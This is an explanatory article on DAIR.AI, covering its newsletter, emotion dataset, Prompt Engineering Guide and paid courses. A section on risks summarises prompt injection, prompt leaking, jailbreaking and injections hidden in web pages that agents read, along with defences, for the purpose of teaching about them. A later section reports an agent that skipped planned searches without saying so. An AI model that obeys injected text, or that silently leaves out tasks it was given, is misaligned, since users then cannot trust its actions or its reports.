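# DAIR.AI: Elvis Saravia's open AI education organisation, from volunteer community to paid academy

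## Origins, mission and the volunteer community, to 2022

DAIR.AI is an education organisation that publishes free learning material about artificial intelligence (AI) and sells courses. The name, written dair.ai in the organisation's early years, stands for Democratizing Artificial Intelligence Research, Education, and Technologies. Elvis Saravia, a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the field of computer science that deals with human language, leads the organisation. He earned his doctorate at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan with the thesis *Towards a Unified Framework for Emotion Recognition* (2019). He designed technical courses at the search-software company Elastic and later worked at Meta AI, where he co-created Galactica, a language model for scientific text.

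DAIR.AI is unrelated to the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a nonprofit that Timnit Gebru founded to do AI research independently of large technology companies.

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to an input. DAIR.AI's early material taught people to work with the models of the day, especially Google's BERT, which developers retrained for tasks such as sorting messages by mood. Most of that material is on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each project there has a repository, a public folder that others can copy and propose changes to. Users can bookmark a repository by giving it a star, so a high star count means that many people took an interest, but not necessarily that they used the material or learned from it.

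### Founding and mission

Saravia introduced himself as "founder and organizer" in *Call for Talks*, an early invitation to speakers. In *Become a sponsor to DAIR.AI*, a page archived in December 2021, he wrote that he had founded the community and now led it, and signed as "Founder and Lead Editor". The biography beside the newsletter's back issues has "Co-Founder" instead, and a later course biography has both titles. DAIR.AI has not publicly named a second founder, or a legal form such as a company or a charity. The exact start date is also unclear, but Saravia wrote on the sponsorship page that he had worked on the project for "a couple of years", which suggests it began around 2019. A new website followed in early 2020.

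On the same page, DAIR.AI asked for $150 a month towards services such as Zoom and described its vision of a hub for developers and educators that puts inclusion and transparency first. Saravia promised there that the content in DAIR.AI's GitHub account would "remain free and open forever", but did not extend this promise to other content.

In issue 14 of the NLP Newsletter, from about August 2020, Saravia named three pillars for the organisation, education, research and technologies, and had a project under way for each. The education project was a new study group on deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks). For research, he wanted volunteers to look for new findings in a collection of 1.7 million scholarly articles that the preprint site arXiv had just released. For technologies, a second team would build open-source search tools for following trends in fields such as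 machine learning.

### The newsletter

In the NLP Newsletter, the community's regular publication, Saravia gathered recent papers, software, courses and blog posts, and readers sent in their own. In issue 7, from about March 2020, Saravia took suggestions by email and Twitter; by the tenth issue, about a month later, there was a web form. An entry was usually a paragraph on what a piece of work did and what its authors claimed for it, with a link. Issue 11 alone covered OpenAI's music generator, a Facebook chatbot, a study of AI-designed tax policy and a Game Boy emulator written in Python. Saravia mostly attributed claims without evaluating them, so the newsletter was more a digest than a review.

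Volunteers then translated the issues into Brazilian Portuguese, Chinese, Arabic, Spanish and other languages. By issue 7, the French and Chinese translators had translated every earlier issue. DAIR.AI kept the originals and translations together on GitHub, where new translators could join. Other volunteers helped with the English text. At the top of issue 14, Saravia thanked two of them, Keshaw Singh and Manikandan Sivanesan, for "significantly contributing" to the edition.

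Early issues had a section called "Ethics in AI". One item covered the dispute over software that reads emotions from faces, in which prominent psychologists argued that there is no evidence for universal expressions, so a face alone cannot reveal what someone feels. By issue 7 the section was called "Creativity, Ethics, and Society" and its contents had broadened to include DeepMind's predicted protein structures for the COVID-19 virus, court cases invented by a language model and a survey of software developers. Later issues still covered ethical concerns. Issue 10 included reproducible research and attacks that steal or poison language models, and in issue 14 Saravia wrote that it was unclear whether applications built on GPT-3, OpenAI's new model, were safe.

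Sebastian Ruder, an NLP researcher with his own newsletter, recommended DAIR.AI's newsletter in *Reviewing, Taking stock, Theme papers, Poisoning and stealing models, Multimodal generation* (2020). He told readers who wanted a wide audience for their articles to send them there or to the project site Made with ML, and called both "excellent resources" for keeping up with the field. This is evidence of the newsletter's standing from someone who knew the work, though Ruder was not a distant observer, since Saravia regularly featured his writing. Ruder was cutting back his own coverage at the time because covering everything had become unsustainable. Saravia made a similar change in issue 14, with fewer themes and more space for each.

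### Contributions through GitHub

People usually contribute to a repository by copying it, changing the copy and asking the maintainer to accept the change. DAIR.AI pointed newcomers to its "issues", GitHub's term for a project's list of open tasks and questions. One repository collected links to readable summaries of important NLP papers. Others held notebooks, documents that mix explanation with runnable code, which a beginner could use to program a neural network from scratch. In the first months of the pandemic, DAIR.AI also published a notebook for building a simple search tool over COVID-19 research papers.

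Some members also wrote articles with DAIR.AI. Saravia announced two in issue 10, one on agents that learn from an unlabelled stream of data and one on software that works out why one paper cites another.

By December 2021 the PyTorch notebooks, named after the programming library they teach, had 449 stars and a series on NLP fundamentals had 337. These modest figures fit Saravia's description of the whole effort as something he maintained with help from others, mostly in spare time and at weekends. Saravia also made all 16 publicly recorded changes to the repository *ML and NLP Paper Discussions* (2020), which suggests that much of the upkeep fell to him. The record doesn't show who contributed the ideas, because the repository mainly links to notes that participants could have written elsewhere.

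### Talks and study groups

In 2020 the community also began to meet, always online. DAIR.AI announced events on Meetup, held them on Zoom and continued the discussions in Slack, a group chat service.

The paper discussions came first. In issue 11, from about May 2020, Saravia reported that over 124 people had registered for the opening session and that a large share of them took part. The session covered the paper on Google's T5, a model that treats every language task as turning one text into another, and a second session covered it in more depth. The group's dated list has eight papers, all discussed on Saturdays from 2 May to 4 July 2020. On 6 June members discussed the GPT-3 paper, nine days after OpenAI released it. In other weeks they discussed whether a system can learn language from text alone, and methods for learning from images.

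DAIR.AI relied on speakers to propose their own talks. They emailed Saravia a title, a photograph and a description of one to three paragraphs. The subject could be a paper, an open-source project, a code walkthrough or practical advice on research and engineering. DAIR.AI scheduled and advertised each talk and moderated the questions, with the whole session kept within an hour. It shared some recordings on YouTube and in its newsletter, which gave those speakers a larger audience than the live call.

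Saravia made it even easier to take part in *Keep Learning ML*, a weekly one-hour session in which anyone could present something they had come across in machine learning (ML). Each presenter added one to three slides to a shared presentation and spoke for no more than five minutes. The subject could be a bug they had fixed, a philosophical view or a piece of news. People could also just listen. Saravia discouraged self-promotion and talk of commercial products, and asked everyone to follow a code of conduct.

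The deep learning study group was closer to a course. It was named after *Dive into Deep Learning*, a free online textbook. More than 150 learners joined the first live session, around August 2020, for an overview of deep learning lasting over an hour. Saravia planned the second session around the mathematics learners would need, including probability and linear algebra.

Both attendance figures come from DAIR.AI itself and describe opening sessions, when interest tends to be highest. They show that a volunteer group could attract a large online audience in 2020, but they don't measure how many people stayed or what they learned.

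### ML Visuals and the emotion dataset

ML Visuals, an early DAIR.AI project, was useful even to people who never attended its events. It is a set of figures and templates that researchers can adapt for their own papers instead of drawing neural network diagrams from scratch. It has since gathered nearly 17,000 GitHub stars, far more than the early notebooks had.

The other project is a dataset for training software to recognise emotion in text, and it grew out of Saravia's doctoral research. In *CARER*, Saravia, Liu and colleagues (2018) described how they built the original collection. They chose eight emotions and 339 Twitter hashtags to represent them, such as #grief for sadness and #worried for fear. They then collected English tweets with those hashtags and treated the hashtag at the end of each tweet as its correct label. This method, called distant supervision, keeps costs low by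 using clues already in the data instead of human labelling. It produced about 664,000 labelled tweets, but they were unevenly distributed, with 214,454 for sadness and only 3,975 for anticipation.

The team tested a new method on these tweets. It picked out short word patterns typical of emotional writing ("what a", followed by a word such as "day") and fed them to a neural network. The method scored 0.79 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong labels and missed cases. The best outside method tested scored 0.65. An answer counted as correct if it matched the tweet's hashtag, so the result is harder to interpret than it looks.

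DAIR.AI released a public dataset around May 2020, with a notebook on how to train BERT on it. Most people now find the dataset on Hugging Face, where the *Dataset Card for "emotion"* lists six emotions: sadness, joy, love, anger, fear and surprise. The paper's version had eight, including disgust, trust and anticipation but not love. The full public set has 416,809 messages, and a smaller set of 20,000 comes ready for training and testing. The licence limits use to education and research. The card's sections on labelling and possible biases are blank.

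Others adopted the dataset. Moshe Wasserblat of Intel AI included results on it in a 2020 talk about making BERT faster. *MTEB* (2022), a benchmark that compares methods for turning text into numbers, includes an emotion task built on it. *Large Language Models on Fine-grained Emotion Detection Dataset with Data Augmentation* (2024) used it to fine-tune BERT, and *Quality-Controlled Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations with Identity-Based Transfer Learning* (2025) used it as one of five text sources. Teachers also use it, as in dallard.tech's *Training transformer on text classification*. DAIR.AI started a follow-up, *Multilingual Emotion Analysis Research*, to collect similar data in other languages.

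Users of the dataset sometimes describe its contents differently. The 2025 paper lists five emotions and leaves out love, while the dallard.tech lesson lists disgust instead of love. A fuller dataset card would probably have prevented these discrepancies.

The labels are a more serious problem. In a copy of the data on Hugging Face, the sentence "i didnt feel humiliated" is labelled sadness, as if only the last word counted. Another message, about going from hopeless to hopeful in good company, is also labelled sadness. Someone has since published a version on Hugging Face that balances the categories, because the original was unbalanced and had duplicates, but rebalancing doesn't correct wrong labels.

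Researchers have criticised the hashtag method in general. *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) warns that such labels may not match how people perceive or express emotion. Štajner (2021) tested the method directly in *Exploring Reliability of Gold Labels for Emotion Detection in Twitter*. Six trained annotators read 210 tweets from another researcher's older collection, which also used the last hashtag as the label, and chose the emotion they thought the writer felt. For 42.4% of the tweets, none of the six chose the hashtag's emotion. This share was highest for tweets labelled fear, at 71.4%. All six chose disgust for one of these, which complained of dirty underwear on the floor of a men's room.

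The difficulty of the task explains some of that gap, since any two annotators agreed only about half the time. But an annotator and the hashtag agreed just 28% of the time, so difficulty can't explain all of it. The sample was small, and Štajner's percentages do not carry over to DAIR.AI's tweets, but the CARER paper used the same labelling rule. A model that scores well on such data may have learned which hashtag people would add to a sentence, which is only loosely related to what they felt when they wrote it.

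## The Prompt Engineering Guide and the other open repositories, from December 2022

DAIR.AI's early material was about retraining language models such as BERT. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, anyone could give a model a task by describing it in ordinary words. Researchers call such a description a prompt, and prompt engineering means designing and testing prompts so that the model does a task well. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates DAIR.AI's repository on the subject to 16 December 2022. The repository became the Prompt Engineering Guide ("the Guide"), a free reference that DAIR.AI also publishes as a website.

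On the Guide's *About* (2023) page, DAIR.AI credited three earlier works: OpenAI's Cookbook (a collection of code examples), a survey of prompting research, and Learn Prompting (another free guide).

DAIR.AI says that on 21 February 2023 the Guide reached first place on Hacker News, a forum where programmers vote on links. It also lists articles in The Wall Street Journal, Forbes and MarkTechPost that featured the Guide. The Forbes article, from April 2023, was headlined "Mom, Dad, I Want To Be A Prompt Engineer". By January 2024, volunteer translations had made the Guide available in 13 languages.

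### Contents and upkeep

In late 2024 the Guide's table of contents had 68 entries. Sixteen covered individual techniques and ten covered particular models, such as GPT-4 and Gemini. The rest included ready-made prompts, applications such as generating code, and lists of papers, tools and datasets. DAIR.AI had also recorded a one-hour lecture, with slides and a notebook. The 2023 edition was much smaller, with eleven techniques and three models. DAIR.AI has since extended the Guide to context engineering (designing everything a model sees when it works) and AI agents (systems in which a language model chooses steps and uses tools to reach a goal).

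The Guide has an MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change or sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. This gives readers a firmer guarantee than Saravia's earlier promise to keep the GitHub content free, because existing copies stay free whatever DAIR.AI decides later.

Readers can propose a correction through an "Edit" button on each page. Translators send their work through GitHub too, and DAIR.AI explains how to run the site locally to check a new translation. Some translations are partial. On the Russian page on *Self-Consistency*, for instance, the explanation is in Russian but the worked example is in English.

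By April 2024 the repository had 997 recorded changes from 197 people, according to Ecosyste.ms. The busiest contributor, presumably Saravia, had made about 41% of them. The Guide was still much more of a joint effort than the 2020 paper discussions, where Saravia made every recorded change. By December 2024 the repository had 1,458 changes and 302 accepted proposals, according to RepositoryStats' *dair-ai / Prompt-Engineering-Guide*. Readers had opened 207 issues, 138 of which were still open.

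Work has slowed since then. Beam's *Is dair-ai/Prompt-Engineering-Guide still actively maintained?* (2026), an automated assessment from October 2026, dates the last change to 11 March 2026 and classifies the project as "dying". Beam says it applies that label aggressively, and a reference work doesn't need weekly changes to be useful. But even before March, some of the edits had little to do with teaching. The latest change in the edit history of *ReAct Prompting*, one of the technique pages, is from February 2026, when Saravia updated the links to DAIR.AI's courses.

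### How the Guide teaches prompting

Most technique pages start from a research paper. DAIR.AI summarises the idea in a paragraph or two, then gives a prompt that readers can copy and its output. The pages also show prompts that fail, and a failure on one page often introduces the technique on the next.

Few-shot prompting means putting a few solved examples in the prompt before the real task. In *Few-shot Prompting*, DAIR.AI takes its first example from the GPT-3 paper by Brown and colleagues (2020), in which a model is given the definition of an invented word and then uses it correctly in a sentence. DAIR.AI also reports a finding by Min and colleagues (2022) that the examples can help even when their labels are wrong, because they still show the model the format and the range of possible answers.

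DAIR.AI then gave the model a harder task, which was to judge whether the odd numbers in the list 15, 32, 5, 13, 82, 7, 1 add up to an even number. They don't, since 15 + 5 + 13 + 7 + 1 = 41. With no examples, the model answered that the sum was 107 and that 107 was even. DAIR.AI then gave it four similar lists as examples, each with only "True" or "False" as the answer. The model answered "True", which was still wrong.

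Chain-of-thought prompting adds the missing working to the examples. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, DAIR.AI uses the same lists but writes out each sum before the answer. One example states that 9, 15 and 1 make 25, so the claim is false. This time the model added the five odd numbers, got 41 and answered "False". It also answered correctly when the prompt included only one worked example.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the technique. Given eight worked examples, a model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) set a record on GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths problems. DAIR.AI also teaches a version from Kojima and colleagues (2022) that needs no examples. The user adds "Let's think step by step" to the question.

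Self-consistency, from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* by Wang and colleagues (2022), has the model solve the same problem several times and takes the most common answer. Suppose it attempts the odd-number task three times, reaching 41 twice and 40 once because it overlooks the 1. The majority answer is then "False", which is correct. DAIR.AI's own example is a riddle about a speaker whose sister was half their age when the speaker was 6. The model has to work out the sister's age when the speaker is 70. Two attempts gave the correct answer, 67, and one gave 35.

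ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, is for questions that a model can't answer reliably from memory. The model writes a thought, takes an action such as a web search, reads the result and repeats the cycle until it can answer. Google Research's paper *ReAct* explains that actions bring back information from outside, while thoughts only add to the text that the model works from.

In *ReAct Prompting*, DAIR.AI uses an example from the original paper by Yao and colleagues (2022). The model has to find the elevation of the region that one part of the Colorado orogeny, an ancient mountain-building event, extends into. It searches for the event and finds that the region is the High Plains. Its next search is too vague, so it adds "United States" and finds the range, 1,800 to 7,000 feet.

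DAIR.AI also reports the paper's less favourable results. ReAct beat chain-of-thought on a fact-checking test but did worse on questions that require several facts, and an unhelpful search result could derail it. Switching between ReAct and self-consistent chain-of-thought generally worked best.

### Tests on newer models

These techniques date from 2020 to 2022, when models usually reasoned step by step only if prompted to. Many newer models do so by default, so the techniques improve their answers less.

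In *ReasonLab*, the IBM researchers Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) measured the difference by testing eight prompting techniques on ten sets of multiple-choice questions, in subjects including medicine, physics and mathematics. They used the same questions, models and method of extracting answers for every technique.

Eight of the models were given no instruction to reason apart from any in the prompt. They answered 48.27% of the questions correctly when asked directly and 52.68% when told to work step by step, a gain of 4.41 percentage points. Four other prompts that encouraged reasoning raised accuracy by 3.92 to 4.69 points, and the differences among the five prompts were not significant. On four models with built-in reasoning, no technique raised accuracy by more than 0.51 points.

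Another technique, in which models first wrote a background document and then used it to answer, lowered accuracy by 2.95 points. The Guide has a page on a similar idea, generated knowledge prompting.

Preet and colleagues also tested switching on a model's built-in reasoning, which added 12.74 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 2.10 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. For multiple-choice questions, users of such models would therefore usually gain more from checking this setting than from polishing the prompt's wording. The result may not apply to long written answers or to agents, which the team did not test.

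Research on smaller models supports this. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that "think step by step" still helped, but much less than Kojima and colleagues had reported. Carefully chosen examples could still improve results, probably because they were relevant rather than because they included reasoning steps.

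The role of worked examples also seems to have changed. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) compared them with the bare step-by-step instruction on mathematical problems. The examples did not improve the reasoning of recent strong models, which tended to ignore their content, although they may still help weaker ones. They mainly got the answer into the expected format, which is still a good reason to use few-shot prompting, especially when another program has to read the output.

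The evidence on self-consistency is more mixed. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) found clear gains for small models in Alibaba's Qwen family. With 16 attempts instead of one, a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 70.1% to 80.9% on GSM8K. A 7-billion-parameter model had less room to improve on that test and rose from 90.1% to 93.4%, but it went from 67.9% to 74.4% on the harder MATH-500. These gains required about 16 times as much generated text. For the same amount of text, self-consistency also beat two methods in which a model criticises and revises its own answer.

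*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found smaller benefits. On MATH-500, the accuracy of Google's Flash-Lite model improved up to about ten attempts, levelled off and then fell slightly after 15, while the cost kept rising.

Voting can do harm on very hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested it on the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting backfired on 56.6% of the questions for one small model family and on 65.7% for another. Self-consistency picks the model's most common answer, so it corrects occasional slips but reinforces a wrong answer that the model gives more often than the right one. For example, if a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, the wrong answer will almost always win with enough votes.

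Another common piece of advice is to tell the model that it is an expert. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* describes a test of six models on graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. Expert personas did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Preet and colleagues similarly found that asking for step-by-step reasoning "as a reliability engineer" worked no better than asking for it without the persona.

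DAIR.AI has not worked these findings into the technique pages. The newest research in *Few-shot Prompting* is from 2023, and in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting* it is from 2022, though both pages advertise a much newer course. A reader could easily conclude that worked examples are still the standard way to get a strong model to reason.

*ReAct Prompting* describes a cycle of thinking, acting and reading the result. The cycle is still a good introduction to how agents work, and DAIR.AI teaches it in a course on agents. But the sample code calls text-davinci-003, which OpenAI shut down in January 2024, so it no longer runs as printed.

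### Risks and misuses

The Guide's chapter on risks, *Risks & Misuses*, is short. In late 2024 it had an overview and three topic pages, which made up four of the 68 entries, though the collection of ready-made prompts had a further entry on adversarial prompting. One page covers factuality (whether what a model writes is true), another covers biases, and the third, *Adversarial Prompting in LLMs*, covers text written to make a model misbehave. The chapter already had these three topics in 2023, so it did not grow with the rest of the Guide.

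Its main subject is prompt injection. Applications often combine the developer's instructions with text from someone else, such as a message to translate, in a single prompt. If that text contains instructions, the model may follow those instead of the developer's. DAIR.AI also covers prompt leaking, in which an attacker gets the model to reveal confidential instructions, and jailbreaking, in which a user gets it to ignore its safety rules.

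DAIR.AI describes several defences and their weaknesses. The simplest is to warn the model that the text may try to change its task. DAIR.AI found that this worked in its example but notes that it isn't guaranteed to work. Developers can also put the outside text in quotation marks or a structured format. Someone got past one version of this defence, and DAIR.AI could not get another version to work. The programmer Simon Willison suggested handling instructions and outside text separately, as developers do to protect databases from a similar attack. DAIR.AI thought this could be safer but less flexible.

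Armstrong and Gorman (2022) proposed using a second model to screen each prompt before the main model receives it. They told the screening model to act as a particular researcher with a strong security mindset. The Wharton test gives some reason to doubt that such a persona helps, although it measured exam-style accuracy rather than attack detection.

The most demanding option is to retrain a model on hundreds or thousands of examples of a single task, so that it relies less on written instructions. DAIR.AI suggested this might be the best protection available, but acknowledged that the field had no easy or widely accepted defence.

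Much of this advice is old. DAIR.AI published an early version, *Adversarial Prompting*, in February 2023, and the newest reference on the current page is from January 2024. The examples use text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and DAIR.AI warns that some attacks may no longer work on newer models.

A bigger problem is that the examples deal with text sent straight to a model, while an agent also reads search results and other people's documents. An attacker could hide an injection in a web page that the agent's user never sees. *Adversarial Prompting in LLMs* doesn't cover this risk or ways to limit what an agent can do once an attack succeeds, though a developer who had just learned ReAct from the Guide would need to know about both.

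### The other repositories

ML Papers of the Week continues the work of the NLP Newsletter and, like it, is a digest rather than a review. Each week DAIR.AI lists a few machine learning papers, with a short summary of each and a link to the original. It calls them the week's "top" papers without defining the term, so the selection depends on editorial judgement.

Three other repositories are for slower study. ML YouTube Courses lists free video courses, ML Course Notes collects notes on university lectures, and ML Papers Explained has explanations of important papers and concepts.

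By March 2026, ML YouTube Courses had about 17,100 stars, ML Papers of the Week 12,300, ML Papers Explained 8,500 and ML Course Notes 6,400, all far fewer than the Guide. In June 2025, Ecosyste.ms counted 133,347 stars across DAIR.AI's repositories, 44% of them for the Guide.

### Stars and learners

The Guide had 43,494 stars in April 2024, 51,200 that December, 58,844 in June 2025, about 72,000 in March 2026 and 78,530 that October. In December 2024 RepositoryStats ranked it 255th among nearly 600,000 repositories. Beam counted 802 new stars in the 30 days before its October 2026 assessment, although nobody had changed the repository for seven months.

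DAIR.AI has also announced much larger numbers of learners. It claimed to have passed 800,000 in June 2023, and Saravia replaced that figure in *update README* with 3 million for January 2024. DAIR.AI did not explain in either announcement how it counts learners. People can read the Guide without an account, so the totals may well count website visitors, including those who opened only one page.

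## Paid courses and the Academy, 2023 to 2026

DAIR.AI was seeking $150 a month in sponsorship and had reached 0% of that goal when the Internet Archive saved its appeal page on 26 December 2021. Supporters could give as little as $2 a month, and Saravia wrote on the page that costs were holding back the community's plans.

### Courses through Sphere and Maven

The Guide gave DAIR.AI an audience for paid teaching. Five months after starting the Guide, DAIR.AI announced a live prompt engineering course with Sphere, a training company, scheduled for May 2023. It promised hands-on practice and a certificate in *Prompt Engineering Course* (2023). DAIR.AI later moved to Maven, a marketplace for live online courses, citing "high demand" in an updated version of *Prompt Engineering Course*.

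On Maven, Saravia taught an advanced course for people who knew Python and a beginners' course, *LLMs for Everyone*, for non-programmers. The beginners' course included four 90-minute live sessions, an optional office hour and a half-hour call with Saravia. Students could get a full refund until the halfway point. Much of the syllabus, including few-shot prompting, chain-of-thought and ReAct, was already free in the Guide, so students were paying mainly for exercises, the company of other students and Saravia's time. Maven no longer offers the course.

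DAIR.AI also began selling services to companies. *Our Services* (2023), a page DAIR.AI added to the Guide that May, offered staff training and consulting. Another version of *Our Services* also lists paid talks. By late 2025, DAIR.AI was offering to build AI systems for customers, according to *Services*.

### The Academy and its prices

By November 2024 DAIR.AI had its own course site on Thinkific, a service that hosts online courses. *Prompt Engineering Courses* announced the site's first course, an introduction to prompt engineering, with 20% off for the first 500 students. That month's *Prompt Engineering Guide* used the name DAIR.AI Academy ("the Academy") and advertised a 35% Black Friday discount.

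The Academy now has its own address, academy.dair.ai. The edit history of *Prompt Engineering Courses* shows that Saravia switched the Guide's course links to it on 2 February 2026, so the site had probably opened by then. The move may have been gradual, because DAIR.AI also used Thinkific to advertise a live course that began three weeks later.

DAIR.AI has sold courses both singly and through a subscription called Pro. These are its listed prices from late 2025 onwards, before discounts:

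| Offer | Date | Price | What it included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro membership | Late 2025 | $49 a month or $350 a year | Six recorded courses, live events, weekly office hours, certificates |
| Building Effective AI Agents with n8n, live | 17 November to 11 December 2025 | $1,199 | Recorded lessons, at least eight live question sessions, a certificate |
| Claude Code for Everyone, live | 23 February to 4 March 2026 | $899 | Four two-hour sessions, recordings, a certificate |
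| Elements of AI Agents | March 2026 | Free | 30 text lessons, a certificate |
| Claude Code for Everyone | July 2026 | $799 | Training in building agents and apps with Claude Code |

The July price comes from DAIR.AI's home page, *Empowering AI Builders & Creators*. The page listed the agents course and a shorter course under Pro membership but did not give the price of Pro.

These sums are far larger than the ones Saravia asked for in 2021. Three members paying monthly bring in $147 a month, almost all of the old monthly sponsorship goal. One place on the live agents course cost about eight times that goal.

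The price of the agents course also depended heavily on its format. When DAIR.AI launched it in August 2025, only Pro members could take it. They had weekly live office hours, and DAIR.AI called the subscription very affordable because live courses elsewhere usually cost more than $1,000. Three months later, it was selling a live run of the course for $1,199. Pro still included about 4.5 hours of recorded video for the course, so a student who could work alone could save $849 by buying a year of Pro instead. The main drawback was that Pro members lost access to everything when their subscription ended, while live students could keep the materials indefinitely.

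DAIR.AI told students on the live run to expect other costs: $10 to $15 in charges for using language models, at least $5 of credit with OpenAI and a month's subscription to Replit, a service for building apps. They also needed the paid online version of n8n, the software the course teaches.

The deadlines may not be firm. DAIR.AI still advertised the discount code for the "first 500 students" on Guide pages after August 2025, at least nine months after the launch. Either fewer than 500 people had used it or DAIR.AI had extended the offer.

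Most of the evidence for the courses' value comes from DAIR.AI, which sells them. Its advertising quotes a chief executive who credits the Claude Code course with a tenfold rise in daily productivity, but that is a personal impression, and DAIR.AI chose which comments to print. *Prompt Engineering Courses* lists Microsoft, Google and Apple among the organisations where past learners worked. A company could be listed because one employee enrolled privately, so the list doesn't show that those companies chose the training or paid for it.

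### Free pages, paid courses and the 2021 promise

The Guide is now also where DAIR.AI advertises. Its pages have carried a banner with 20% off a Claude Code course, and DAIR.AI describes the paid courses as a complement to the Guide. The Academy's site has a similar arrangement. Readers can browse *AI Papers of the Week* (2023), an index of 1,760 research papers, for free, under a banner for a course called "Vibe Coding AI Apps with Claude Code". (Vibe coding means describing a program in ordinary words and letting an AI system write it.)

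DAIR.AI also reuses material from its courses in the Guide. It states on two pages, *Context Engineering for AI Agents* and *Context Engineering Deep Dive*, that their content comes from its paid course on agents. Readers get the explanation and an agent's full instructions for free, but DAIR.AI directs them to the course for the downloadable templates and further tips.

DAIR.AI has kept Saravia's 2021 promise about its GitHub content, as worded. The Guide, the early notebooks and ML Visuals are still free, and the Guide has grown. The promise did not cover recorded lessons on another site, live teaching or office hours, which make up most of what DAIR.AI sells.

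But Saravia also wrote more broadly in the appeal that he had decided "to keep everything free and open to everyone". This described his policy at the time and didn't commit him to it permanently, but a volunteer could easily have taken it as the spirit of the project. That policy has ended, and volunteers' work on the Guide helped build the audience that DAIR.AI now sells courses to. The Guide's licence allows this, and the income may help pay for free material, but contributors who joined a volunteer community might still feel that the terms had changed.

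Some Pro benefits have become available for free since the move. Certificates on Thinkific were a benefit of Pro, but the free text course *Elements of AI Agents* comes with one. Its five modules cover what agents are, how they reason, their tools and memory, multi-agent systems, and real-world uses. Live events were for Pro members only in 2025, according to the *DAIR.AI Academy Calendar*, but Saravia gave six free ones between April and August 2026. *Join Our Live Events* lists them with recordings. The figure beside each session, probably the number of sign-ups, fell from 397 for one in April to 80 in August. Even the highest figure is far below the millions of learners that DAIR.AI claims.

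### What the courses teach

The courses have shifted their focus from writing prompts to building agents. Of the six courses in Pro in late 2025, three were about agents, one was about prompting, and two were about connecting a model to outside information. One of the agent courses uses n8n, software in which people build automated processes by joining blocks on a screen, so students don't have to write code. Its projects include a customer support agent.

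Suppose a customer asks an online shop whether they can return headphones they have opened. A language model needs the shop's rules to answer reliably, and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is one way to supply them. The developer splits the shop's documents into short passages and uses a second model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When the question arrives, the program converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and adds them to the prompt. The model then bases its answer on the returns policy. In "agentic" RAG, which the course teaches, the agent decides whether to search and what to search for, and can try again if the first results are poor.

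The answer may also depend on when the customer bought the headphones. To find the date, the agent needs tool calling. The developer gives the model a description of each available tool, such as one that looks up an order. The model outputs the tool's name and the order number, and ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the model's context. The model chooses a tool largely from these descriptions, which is why the course has a separate lesson on improving them.

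The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a shared standard for these connections. Without a standard, a developer may have to write a separate connection for every combination of application and tool, so four applications and five tools would need 20 connections. With MCP, each application and tool needs to support the standard only once, so the same set would need nine implementations.

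Claude Code for Everyone applies many of the same ideas to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Students set it up, write reusable instructions and create sub-agents that handle parts of a job, then build, test and publish an app. DAIR.AI aims the course at marketers, analysts and scientists as well as engineers.

### The deep research agent

The Guide's best example of context engineering is an agent that researches a question on the web and writes a report. It turns the question into three searches, enters them in a spreadsheet, runs them and marks each one as done. For a question about electric car batteries, the searches might cover prices, manufacturers and recycling.

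The early version of the agent often planned three searches but ran only two, without explaining why it skipped the third. The battery report might therefore have had nothing on recycling. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, DAIR.AI traces this to the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's question. The prompt had no explicit rule about completing every task, so the agent decided which searches were needed.

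DAIR.AI's new rules require the agent to run each planned search or state why it is unnecessary. The agent must merge overlapping searches before it starts, and update a task log after every action with each search's wording, status, results and time. The log lets the developer see which search the agent missed and when, though it doesn't make the agent more reliable by itself.

In the log, the agent labelled finished searches "completed" on some runs and "done" or "finished" on others, so any software that looked for one particular word would miss some of them. DAIR.AI fixed this by specifying the labels.

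DAIR.AI also changed the design. In the first version, one agent planned the work, searched, kept the records and wrote the report. Its context grew so long that it lost track of searches and missed updates to the log. *Context Engineering Deep Dive* explains that DAIR.AI then moved the searching to a second agent, which receives only the search terms. The planning agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the search agent on the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

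The instructions printed in *Context Engineering Deep Dive* make the diagnosis less clear-cut. They tell the agent to execute each search task, but also to use its tools in whatever order makes most sense and to "be efficient". DAIR.AI says that it included this line deliberately, partly so that the agent could run only two searches if two were enough. It therefore meant to allow the behaviour that it treats as a fault on the other page.

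Its advice on strict rules conflicts too. *Context Engineering Deep Dive* recommends them for finished products that need complete and consistent results, and suggests forbidding the agent to skip any search, even one that seems redundant. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* gives a very similar rule as an example of too much constraint. Both can be right for different jobs, since a legal search may need every step while a quick summary doesn't, but a beginner who reads only one of the pages would miss half of the advice.

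The example is more useful for learning how to find a fault than as evidence that the repair worked. DAIR.AI suggests measuring the agent's task completion rate, consistency and errors, along with user satisfaction and debugging time, but reports no results for any of these. It also doesn't give the number of runs, or how often the agent skipped a search before and after the changes.

Language models vary from run to run, so a few good runs are weak evidence. An agent that skipped a search half the time would still complete all its searches in three straight runs one time in eight. DAIR.AI also changed the instructions, the labels and the design without testing each separately, so nobody can tell which change helped most. A third search may just repeat the other two rather than improve the report, and DAIR.AI didn't compare the quality of the reports.

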